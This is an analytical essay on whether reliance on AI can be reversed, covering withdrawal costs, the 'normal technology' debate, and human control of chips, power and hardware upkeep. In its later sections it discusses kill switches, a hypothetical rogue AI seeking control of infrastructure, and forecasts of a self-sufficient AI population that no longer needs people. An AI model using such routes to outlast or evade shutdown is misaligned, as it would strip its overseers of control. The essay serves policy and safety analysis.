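# The case that reliance on AI will remain reversible

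## What it means for reliance on AI to be reversible

Whether reliance on AI is reversible depends on whether people could remove an AI system from the work it does if they came to want to. Companies, public offices and individuals use AI to write software, answer customers, draft documents and prepare decisions. Some could stop tomorrow and lose little, but those that have let go the staff who used to do the work, or never hired any, would find stopping much harder. Writers on AI disagree about which situation will be more common, and so about whether societies will keep a real choice over how much AI they use.

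Many plans for dealing with a dangerous AI system end with someone switching it off, but an off switch is of little use if people rely on the system too much to press it. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that these plans need people to judge correctly when a system should stop, and then to act on that judgment while they still benefit from the system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe an organisation that keeps legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet struggles to intervene because it has no other workable way of doing the job.

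### Reliance, dependence and lock-in

Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology. Diffusion is the slower spread of the technology through an economy as work, skills, organisations and rules change around it. People who regularly use AI for a task rely on it, even if they could still do the task without it. The fallback is the people, skills, equipment and procedures that could do the work without AI. Reliance becomes dependence when the fallback has shrunk so far that removing the AI would cause serious loss. For example, a translator who runs every text through an AI model but could still translate without it relies on the model, while a translation agency that has kept only the model and one project manager depends on it.

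The meaning of "dependence" varies. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, applies the word to any useful tool that has become part of a daily routine, and does not treat dependence as a problem in itself. An engineer who uses a tool this way relies on it, but it becomes clear whether the engineer depends on it in the stronger sense only when the tool is off.

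*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction in its analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude. At the bottom of its scale for reliance and dependency, AI is one tool among many and the user gets on normally without it. Next come habitual checking and some discomfort when the AI is away, then real difficulty functioning, and at the top a user who cannot get through the day without it. Heavy use alone does not move anyone up the scale. The paper also notes that losing a skill need not disempower a person, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars may still have GPS. That seems right as long as GPS works, but a sailor who has to do without it can no longer fall back on the stars.

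Withdrawal means removing AI from a task, an organisation, a sector or an economy, in part or in full. The withdrawal cost is everything lost between removing the AI and restoring the service by other means. The idea dates back to at least 1980, when David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology, used "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision (Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He also argued that society can easily steer a technology early on but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. The cost of withdrawing AI may likewise rise before anyone has a strong reason to withdraw it.

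A technology is locked in when switching away from it is so expensive or difficult that even people who would rather not have it keep it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and survives although many now think its layout is poor. Lock-in can exist without much dependence. If every keyboard changed its layout overnight, typing would be slow and irritating for a while, but little worse would happen. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that later inventions keep improving. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone write that trying to eliminate it now, by contrast, would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how closely it will come to resemble electricity in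 this respect, and how soon.

### Ability, affordability and willingness

Reliance on AI is reversible if those in charge can end it in the time they have, with consequences they can bear. These are separate tests, and the debate often confuses them. The claim that people can always switch AI off is about ability. The reply that the economy would collapse is about consequences, and the reply that no government would ever do it is about willingness. All three claims could be true at once.

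Being able to reverse reliance on an AI system means that someone can physically and legally stop it. A firm that rents AI over the internet can do this easily by canceling its account. Stopping gets harder as the activity spreads. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process around it, because other copies may still be running, and people or software may already have acted on the outputs. Stopping is harder still with an open-weight model, whose developer has published its numerical parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A government can ban the use of such a model but cannot recall the copies.

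Whether reliance is reversible depends partly on how much is lost by withdrawing and who bears the loss. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore the way a system performs its function. It makes this depend on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the decision, and how well a substitute can replace what was lost. On this account reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, where reversal is no longer possible. It also differs between parties. A two-month delay that a large insurer would absorb might close a small clinic, so the same reliance can be reversible for the insurer and irreversible for the clinic. The loss also has to be weighed against the harm that withdrawal prevents, since people will reasonably accept far more disruption to stop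 a catastrophe than to escape a nuisance.

Willingness is whether those in charge would decide to withdraw. It does not follow from the other tests. Managers may keep a system because it is cheap, even if they could easily do without it, and a frightened government may switch one off at ruinous expense. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone deliberately leave willingness out of their definition. They call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it, even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. By that standard, a change that anybody could undo but nobody wants to undo is reversible. This is a sensible way to study the history of technology, but it is too generous for safety, because the ability to withdraw protects no one if nobody will use it. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that nobody could withdraw because nobody has.

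Two accounts of the same worry show how much the answer depends on the test for reversibility. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain the development of advanced AI, and separates obstacles that make restraint infeasible or costly from those that make it politically difficult. Barnett puts society's dependence on AI in the political group and rates it "difficult" to reverse, whereas the release of a catastrophically dangerous model is rated "almost impossible" to reverse. Barnett also expects the visible costs of restraint to grow but remain smaller than the risks of carrying on. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe dependence as closer to a physical constraint. In their scenario, nobody can disentangle essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, and people have lost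 the skills they would need to take over. If Barnett is right, a determined government could push a withdrawal through. In the other scenario, determination would not help much, because the means of doing the work without AI would be missing. Both accounts are forecasts, and neither is based on a measurement of what withdrawal would cost.

### Levels and degrees of withdrawal

A single user who gives up AI can fall back on memory, books or a colleague. A firm can rehire, or pass work to a competitor for a few months. If every firm in a sector gives up AI at once, these options are more limited, because the firms all want to hire the same experienced people and no competitor has spare capacity. If a whole economy gives it up, outside help can come only from abroad. One firm coping without AI is therefore weak evidence that its sector could, and one person feeling helpless without a chatbot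 is weak evidence about how the economy would cope.

The ability to stop using AI also depends on who is stopping. A user can close a window, but a government that wants AI out of a whole economy has to find the hardware. How hard that is depends on whether the government wants to stop training, which is the process that makes a model, or inference, which is running the finished model to do work. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train and only a few to run, so governments can police training far more easily than use. It helps that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

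Withdrawal also comes in degrees. The mildest is to switch suppliers, which leaves AI in the work and hardly tests the fallback. Going back to an older model gives up some quality. Conitzer considers a society that has come to depend heavily on a very capable AI, which then shuts itself down, and thinks that earlier, slightly weaker systems might fill the gap if the damage does not come too quickly. A further step is to restrict some uses, for instance by barring AI from deciding welfare claims while clerks still use it to draft letters. The last step is to remove AI altogether.

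Barnett's plan is for a partial withdrawal. It would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing but allow existing models to keep running, which would reduce the economic and political disruption. States would power down their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it only as a last resort, and they would then lose the benefits of existing models as well. Writers may disagree about how harmful withdrawal would be because some are thinking of a halt to new models and others of a shutdown of every data centre. How far people need to withdraw depends on what has gone wrong. Changing supplier fixes a fault in one company's model, but not a danger that all advanced models share.

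### Two offices with the same adoption

The amount of AI in use is a poor guide to how hard it would be to remove. In an invented example, two offices each handle 1,000 cases a day and use AI on every one. Without AI, a worker can complete 10 cases a day, so each office would need 100 workers to keep up. Office A kept 90 workers when it brought in AI, and Office B kept 30. Each can recruit 10 workers a month, who start at the end of the month and immediately work at full speed. The offices open every day, and a month has 30 days.

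Both offices now switch the AI off. Office A can complete 900 cases a day, so it falls behind by 100 a day, or 3,000 over the month it takes to reach 100 workers. Office B takes seven months to reach 100 workers.

| Month | Office B's workers | Daily shortfall | Total backlog at month's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 700 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 600 | 39,000 |
| 3 | 50 | 500 | 54,000 |
| 4 | 60 | 400 | 66,000 |
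| 5 | 70 | 300 | 75,000 |
| 6 | 80 | 200 | 81,000 |
| 7 | 90 | 100 | 84,000 |

A survey would show 100% adoption at both offices, but withdrawing the AI would delay 28 times as many cases at office B as at office A. Office B is short of seven times as many workers, and the backlog grows faster than the shortage because a larger shortage also takes longer to fill. If an office needs *n* months of hiring to fill its shortage, the backlog reaches 3,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 cases, which is 3,000 for office A's one month and 84,000 for office B's seven. The backlog remains after staffing returns to 100. With ten more workers than that, office A would clear its backlog in 30 days and office B in 840.

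Both offices pass the test of ability, since each has just switched its AI off. Whether office B can do so without lasting harm depends on the cases it handles. Months of delay to parking permits would be a scandal, but people would get through it, whereas delays to requests for urgent medical treatment would cause some permanent loss. The amount of notice matters as much. Suppose office B leaves the AI running, hires for seven months and only then switches it off. It has 100 workers on the day and no backlog. The transition costs it extra wages instead, which are much easier to plan for. Office B's reliance is therefore reversible if its manager has seven months to prepare, but may not be if the AI has to be switched off tonight.

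Until the day AI is withdrawn, office B looks better run because it pays 60 fewer salaries. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes such savings as a form of debt, because the organisation gains now but runs down the human capability it would need later. The fallback also depends on how well the remaining workers can do the job without AI. If office A's 90 workers had grown so used to AI that they could each manage only 5 cases a day unaided, the office would fall behind by 550 cases on the first day instead of 100. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this kind of decay mathematically. In one setting of the model, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI, roughly one day in a working week, preserves 92% more human capability than having no such rule. The figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from any workplace, but the practice resembles a fire drill and would be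 cheap to try.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust. Other defenders of reversibility point to human control of power and hardware, or to technologies that societies have given up. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that forecasts of gradual human disempowerment leave out the opposition it would provoke. The contrary forecast comes mainly from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect competition to build AI into the economy until people can no longer afford to remove it.

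## The view that adoption will be slow: AI as normal technology

People who expect societies to keep a choice about whether to use AI often start from the claim that it will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for that claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, and they regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The essay is mainly about AI's effects on society and how to govern it, and bears only indirectly on whether anyone could withdraw AI once it is in use.

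Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" in a sense that includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They contrast this with the picture of AI as something like a separate species, which may soon become superintelligent. Their view is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They present the prediction as the median outcome and put no probabilities on it. Some readers still took "normal" to mean unimportant, so the two wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which summarizes the thesis as a long causal chain. In this chain, an advance in a laboratory brings no benefit or harm until someone puts it to use, and people have many chances along the way to shape what happens.

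### From a new method to a changed workplace

The chain begins with invention, the development of new AI methods. Innovation turns these methods into products, and adoption and diffusion follow. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, the next large language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms take up the tool in large numbers. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption, when individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, when organisations and rules change around it.

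| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

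A model that can pass the bar exam is still some way from being a useful product for lawyers, because legal work differs from answering exam questions. Reliability takes longer to achieve than capability. Self-driving cars, for example, arrived much later than their developers expected because so many unusual situations come up on the road, as Prospect notes in its summary of the essay. Once a reliable product exists, people have to find out what it is good for. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

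Narayanan argues that slow adoption also holds back invention, because AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often needs many parties to act together. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in not modernising it.

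### Old models, a sepsis alarm and the electric factory

*AI as Normal Technology* draws some of its evidence from high-stakes prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor cite earlier work in which they and colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods such as regression. Adoption therefore seems to lag far behind invention where mistakes hurt people. But these cases are weak evidence about adoption in work such as drafting and coding, where a person can often catch a mistake easily.

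The essay's best-known example is a tool from Epic, which supplies record-keeping software to American hospitals. The tool predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. University of Michigan researchers tested it on data from 30,000 patients and estimated that it missed about two-thirds of cases while raising many false alarms, according to Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021). Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the tool for their own patients and had defined sepsis differently, as the Pew Charitable Trusts reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. Later results mostly support the researchers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled studies from outside the company and found a score of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had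 reported, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The case is good evidence that a developer's own tests can overstate how well a product works, but weaker evidence that hospitals are slow to adopt one. Health systems commonly install such tools without first checking them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the first version as a penalised regression, which puts it in the same family as the simple models that Narayanan and Kapoor found elsewhere. In November 2022, Epic released a second version that learns from each hospital's own data. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays, though it still produced many false alerts, and hundreds of hospitals have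 installed it. After people noticed the fault, the supplier revised the tool and hospitals kept using sepsis prediction.

Electrification is the main historical analogy. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners first used electricity to turn the same shafts. Giving each machine its own small motor worked better, but factories took decades to switch, according to Newport's *On the Dynamo and Email*, which describes the economist Paul David's research. Without the shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines laid out in the order of the work. Engineers saw this potential by 1900, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's paper, but it made no sense for owners to scrap steam and water plants that still worked. The best electric factories therefore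 appeared first in industries where demand was booming, such as tobacco and metal goods.

Steam was slow as well. According to a 2025 IMF magazine article, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, because steam-powered sectors were at first a small part of the economy. Two cases don't establish a general rule, but they show that a clearly superior technology can take a generation to produce gains because buildings, habits and investment have to change first.

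### Deployment is not diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the common view that AI is already spreading at record speed, arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day by adding it to a chatbot, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that two months is too short for people to rearrange their work, and that the number of users had apparently only doubled a year later.

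Narayanan and Kapoor cite the slow uptake of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after these models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey, which found that most doctors were using AI but counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

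These figures date from 2025 or earlier, and the guide itself reports that use of thinking models later rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. Users did not have to learn or decide anything. A supplier can evidently remove some barriers to diffusion by changing a default setting, and people may come to rely on a capability they never chose to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They add that it makes not using AI "somewhat of an active choice", since people can no longer put off the decision until they have access.

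### Why better AI would still meet the same limits

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a much more capable AI to remove these obstacles, because they think many of the limits lie outside the AI system and cannot be fixed by improving its technical design. A better model does not by itself change the law on medical devices or get an agency to replace its computers. Earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work that AI now does, so the remaining delays tend to lie elsewhere. In law and science, competition can cancel out the gains from AI. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as much, the court gets longer filings and nobody is better off.

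The same reasoning applies to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that it would not lead to superintelligence, because external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems would remain. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Reed examines an argument that reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It holds that an AI improving itself inside an isolated data centre can optimize only for the tests available there. It would get very good at those tests without becoming equally good at real-world work, so further progress would depend largely on deployment and the data it brings.

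The thesis therefore does not depend on AI progress slowing down. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and some of them warmed to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said it was a mistake to do so for that reason, and that a breakthrough the next day should not count against the thesis either. This is consistent, but it means that only evidence about how people and organisations use AI, rather than what it can do, can settle the argument.

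### What had changed by November 2026

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if recursive self-improvement came about. By July 2026 the qualification had moved into the main argument. In his keynote to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, perhaps recursive self-improvement, made future effects unlike past ones. He still saw no milestone a company could reach in the laboratory that would suddenly put everyone out of work.

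Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study these questions. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI changes society.

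The core of the thesis is the same as in 2025, but the argument now depends more on it. A reader of the guide could expect slow change both because institutions move slowly and because AI was far from automating its own research. The argument no longer relies much on the second reason. If institutions adapt quickly, or if firms find ways around the slow ones, the argument would offer little other reason to expect slow change.

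### Two neighbouring views

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi share the historical outlook but ask what kind of thing AI is. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they compare large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which systematically organise relations among people. A model connects its user to the many people whose writing it was trained on, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi see AI as another stage in a long industrial revolution that began two centuries ago. They think its consequences are impossible to predict, though people can study them as they happen.

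Comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies makes withdrawal look harder than calling it a "tool" does. A carpenter can swap a power drill for a hand drill, but a ministry that has come to use AI to pass information between its offices would have to work out again who tells what to whom. Governments often reform markets and bureaucracies, but they seldom abolish one without replacing it.

Lee Vinsel studies how people use technology. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a set of Vinsel's remarks to historians, describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people learn. Early adopters show what is possible, and others try it. They keep what proves useful and stop using the rest. Vinsel finds that people are taking up generative AI in this ordinary way.

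This is the best support in this group of writings for everyday reversibility, since it treats giving up a tool as routine. It applies mainly to people who choose their own tools. Vinsel notes that when a manager imposes a tool, the manager is the one who decides to adopt it. The manager would then also have to decide to stop using it, and may be slower to learn that it does not work. People also find it easiest to give up tools they never found useful. Withdrawal is hard when a system works well but turns out to be dangerous for some other reason.

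### Could AI remove the obstacles itself?

The most prominent reply to the essay came from Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasts superintelligence within a few years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, producing models so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that Alexander did not address their argument. For Alexander, the whole dispute depends on recursive self-improvement, whereas they think the outside limits would remain even if it happened.

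That answer holds only if a very capable AI could not also work on the external limits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, sets out the case that it could. Such a system might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the blogger theahura sees no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, including managing other AIs, and treats the whole debate as a question of whether it can.

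The history of electrification offers some support to both sides. Old factories slowed the change, but the new kind of factory began in industries that were already expanding. A firm founded around AI has no old routines to dismantle and might take customers from firms that do. It would still need licences and be liable for its mistakes. So Narayanan and Kapoor's reply looks strong for medicine or aviation and weaker for software or marketing, where new firms can enter easily. The review finds that current evidence is mixed. People have adopted AI unusually fast, which suggests low barriers, but the lack of an effect on the whole economy fits either slow integration or the early stage of a large change.

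The two camps differ partly in emphasis. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Both sides could measure this gap. In their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), one side expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while the other expects gradual improvement from year to year.

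*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects on different grounds, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about slow diffusion but that this would not make AI normal. Slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and a gradual change can still be unlike any earlier one. Electricity gave people better ways to act on their ideas, whereas AI can take over the thinking. The essay also argues that business sense may not keep poorly controlled systems out of use, because companies racing one another have reason to accept errors.

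The guide had already answered part of this. Narayanan and Kapoor never meant "normal" to suggest mundane or predictable, and they would have called the essay "AI as Technology" if they had thought people would understand the point. Their answer settles the dispute over the word but doesn't address the difference between electricity and AI. That difference matters a good deal for withdrawing from AI, because a technology that does the thinking could reduce people's knowledge of how to do the work more directly than electric motors did.

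Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, criticizes the phrase "normal technology" from the opposite side. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she argues that it implies technology always moves in one direction, presents this as progress, leaves out who holds the power to decide, and hides the possibility of refusing. This is not quite fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who explicitly reject technological determinism and stress human choice throughout. But the choices they have in mind are mostly about how to use AI, which they write "is not going away" and will not shrink to a niche that most people can ignore.

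### From slow to reversible

Suppose that AI does spread over decades. People would then have time to notice harm while few depend on the system, and to keep the staff and procedures that could do the work without it. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), an economic model, shows when going slowly pays. If every organisation adopted AI at once, everyone whose work it displaced would have to adjust on the same day. Spreading adoption out delays the benefits but reduces the cost of adjustment. Write *g* for the size of the gain from the technology, *ΔB* for the benefit lost to delay per unit of that gain, and *ΔC* for the adjustment cost avoided. A slower path is better than instant adoption if

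*g* × *ΔB* < *ΔC*.

The larger the gain from AI, the more adjustment cost a delay has to save to be worthwhile. This is a respectable argument for patience, but every path in the model, fast or slow, leads to full adoption, and the model does not address whether anyone could later reverse it.

Electricity is an awkward precedent for this argument because it spread slowly, yet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use it as an example of a technology that societies could no longer safely remove. The internet also took decades to reach most office jobs, and hardly any employer has since given it up. Part of the reason is that adoption involves a long reorganisation, which is hard to reverse. A factory owner who had moved into a single-storey building without overhead shafts could not return to steam without rebuilding again. Friction slows withdrawal as well as adoption, and hasty, shallow adoption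 may be easier to undo than careful adoption. A hospital that has spent ten years redesigning its wards around AI has much more to undo than one whose staff started using a chatbot last month.

The invented offices from the first section show that the pace of adoption may matter little in the end. An office with 100 workers might bring in AI and then leave seven posts unfilled each year. After ten years it would have 30 workers, the same number as office B. If it then had to switch off the AI, and could hire no faster than office B, it would build up the same backlog of 84,000 cases. It would have had ten annual budgets in which to stop the decline, which is a real advantage over an office that cut 70 posts in a week. But no single year would have seemed like the time to act, and each cut would have saved money.

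Narayanan's slides advise governments to promote diffusion and to invest in what makes automation more useful, such as training and energy. He and Kapoor do not propose using the time that slow adoption allows to prepare for withdrawing from AI. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, but they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials hold back new drugs, for example, they want to know whether testing could be faster. They see much of the friction that slows adoption as something to reform. They have good reasons, since delay also harms people, but anyone who counts on that friction to keep reliance on AI reversible should not expect them to defend all of it.

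The view of AI as normal technology does support steering how AI is used. If harm arises at deployment, regulators, professions and employers can decide which uses to allow and on what terms, and can change those terms later. Some of these decisions would also protect the ability to stop relying on AI. A joint statement by proponents of this view and the *AI 2027* writers calls for keeping AI from autonomously controlling critical systems while letting it spread through the economy. A hospital or power company that followed this advice would keep people in charge of its most critical work, but would still have to make sure they could do that work without AI.

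The *AI 2027* team has since made reversibility an explicit goal. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both comply. They then spend a decade spreading the technology cautiously and keeping the whole process reversible. Governments in that plan need a treaty to secure the time that Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to provide on their own.

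## The view that humans keep physical control of power and hardware

Even if AI spreads quickly, people may still be able to stop it because they control the machines it runs on. AI models run on chips in buildings that need electricity and cooling, and the chips need repairs and eventually replacement. People and governments control all of these. This argument does not depend on how fast firms reorganise. It would apply even to a very capable system, provided it still relied on people to supply its power and repair its hardware.

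IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* describes "we can always just switch it off" as perhaps the most common response among AI researchers, and notes that Alan Turing raised the possibility. The article rejects this response. *Un-unpluggability*, a LessWrong forum essay, recounts a visit to the British foreign ministry, where officials asked, "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" In *Scientific American*, Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued that there was "plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems", partly because AI had developed gradually over decades. AI development has since sped up a great deal, which leaves less time to build such systems.

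The journalist Timothy B. Lee holds a more careful version of this view. In an essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, he wrote that "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources, and so forth", and that a rogue AI would start out controlling none of them. He pointed out that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. To keep this physical control in human hands, Lee advises against putting AI in charge of weapons and other key infrastructure, though he admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to follow that advice.

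Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, tells Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article, that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable." He says that doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible. Whether people could shut AI off therefore depends largely on how many places it runs in and who can reach them.

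### What AI needs to keep running

The large data centres that hold most of the world's AI computing power are also concentrated by country. Most AI chips are in the United States, according to Barnett, so one government has jurisdiction over them.

Chip production is even more concentrated. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. A handful of suppliers provide the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the chips and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest circuits. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, because they all start from the same few places. A rival supply chain would probably be slow to appear, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. But closing the factories would not stop chips already in use, so control over production mainly limits how much AI there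 can be in later years.

Governments can exert control more quickly through electricity. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that a skilled builder can finish a data centre in under a year, while the new generating capacity to power it could take a decade. Grid connections are scarce as a result, and governments already attach conditions to them. Singapore awards capacity for new data centres through a government application process, and the utility Hydro-Québec sets separate terms for cryptocurrency miners. In the European Union, operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts must report their energy use annually. Although these rules are unrelated to dangerous AI, they give officials a record of where the large sites are and, in some places, a way to refuse power to new ones.

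People also do the physical upkeep. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and Lee debate how much of it there is. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current population of AI systems takes tens of millions of people, including miners, power-station crews and chip-factory technicians as well as data-centre staff. Nobody has counted them, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. Lee stresses that these people are widely scattered. If AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do what the machines there cannot.

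### If nobody repaired the hardware

Suppose people stopped maintaining the hardware. If a share *f* of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after *t* years is

(1 − *f*)^*t*.

At an assumed failure rate of 9% a year, 91% of the chips would remain after one year, 75% after three and 62% after five. It would take more than seven years for half of them to fail.

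Power and cooling would fail much sooner because the chips share them. If a cooling loop fails, every chip on it has to shut down or overheat, whereas a single chip can fail without stopping the others. Suppose a data centre needs all 20 of its shared parts, such as pumps, transformers and switchgear, and each has a 95% chance of lasting a year without attention. The chance that they all last *t* years is 0.95 to the power of 20*t*. These figures are also invented, but they show how differently failures of shared parts and of individual chips affect a data centre.

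| Years without repairs | Chips still working | Chance that power and cooling still work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 36% |
| 3 | 75% | 5% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.6% |

Real data centres keep spare equipment, which would improve the odds in the last column. But spare generators need fuel and the grid outside needs repair crews, so today's AI could not last long without people.

This works slowly, though. A data centre might run for weeks or months even if its whole staff walked out. The delay could help in a planned withdrawal. Office B, in the earlier example, could switch off its AI without a backlog if it had seven months to hire, and a government that halted chip production and let existing chips wear out would give employers years.

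Better software could cancel the effect of chips wearing out. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a stock of chips that shrank by 9% in a year could train models as though it had grown to 2.7 times its original size. A government that wanted AI to decline as its hardware wore out would therefore also have to restrict research.

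### Robots and hired hands

AI may not always need human upkeep. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first, it would have to maintain its own power supply and buildings. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, make chips and build power stations. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

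Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects that software holds the robots back more than their bodies do, in which case better AI would soon make existing machines useful. Lee thinks the hands are still far too clumsy. He also worries about maintenance, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week takes more work to repair than it saves. Six years ago he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and expected to see them everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots have not spread as widely as he expected.

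Cotra cites an advance in general-purpose robotics at Google DeepMind, whose videos show robots coping with slight disturbances around them. She expects the technology to improve meaningfully within a couple of years, and would lengthen her forecast for the robot path if progress stalled. Lee would move towards her view if the number of humanoid robots rose quickly, even if they were not very good. The robots in the videos are still far from being able to replace a broken pump in a building that nobody has entered for months.

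Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge, such as which settings a particular machine needs, is in workers' heads. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her forecast assumes that both kinds of progress happen together.

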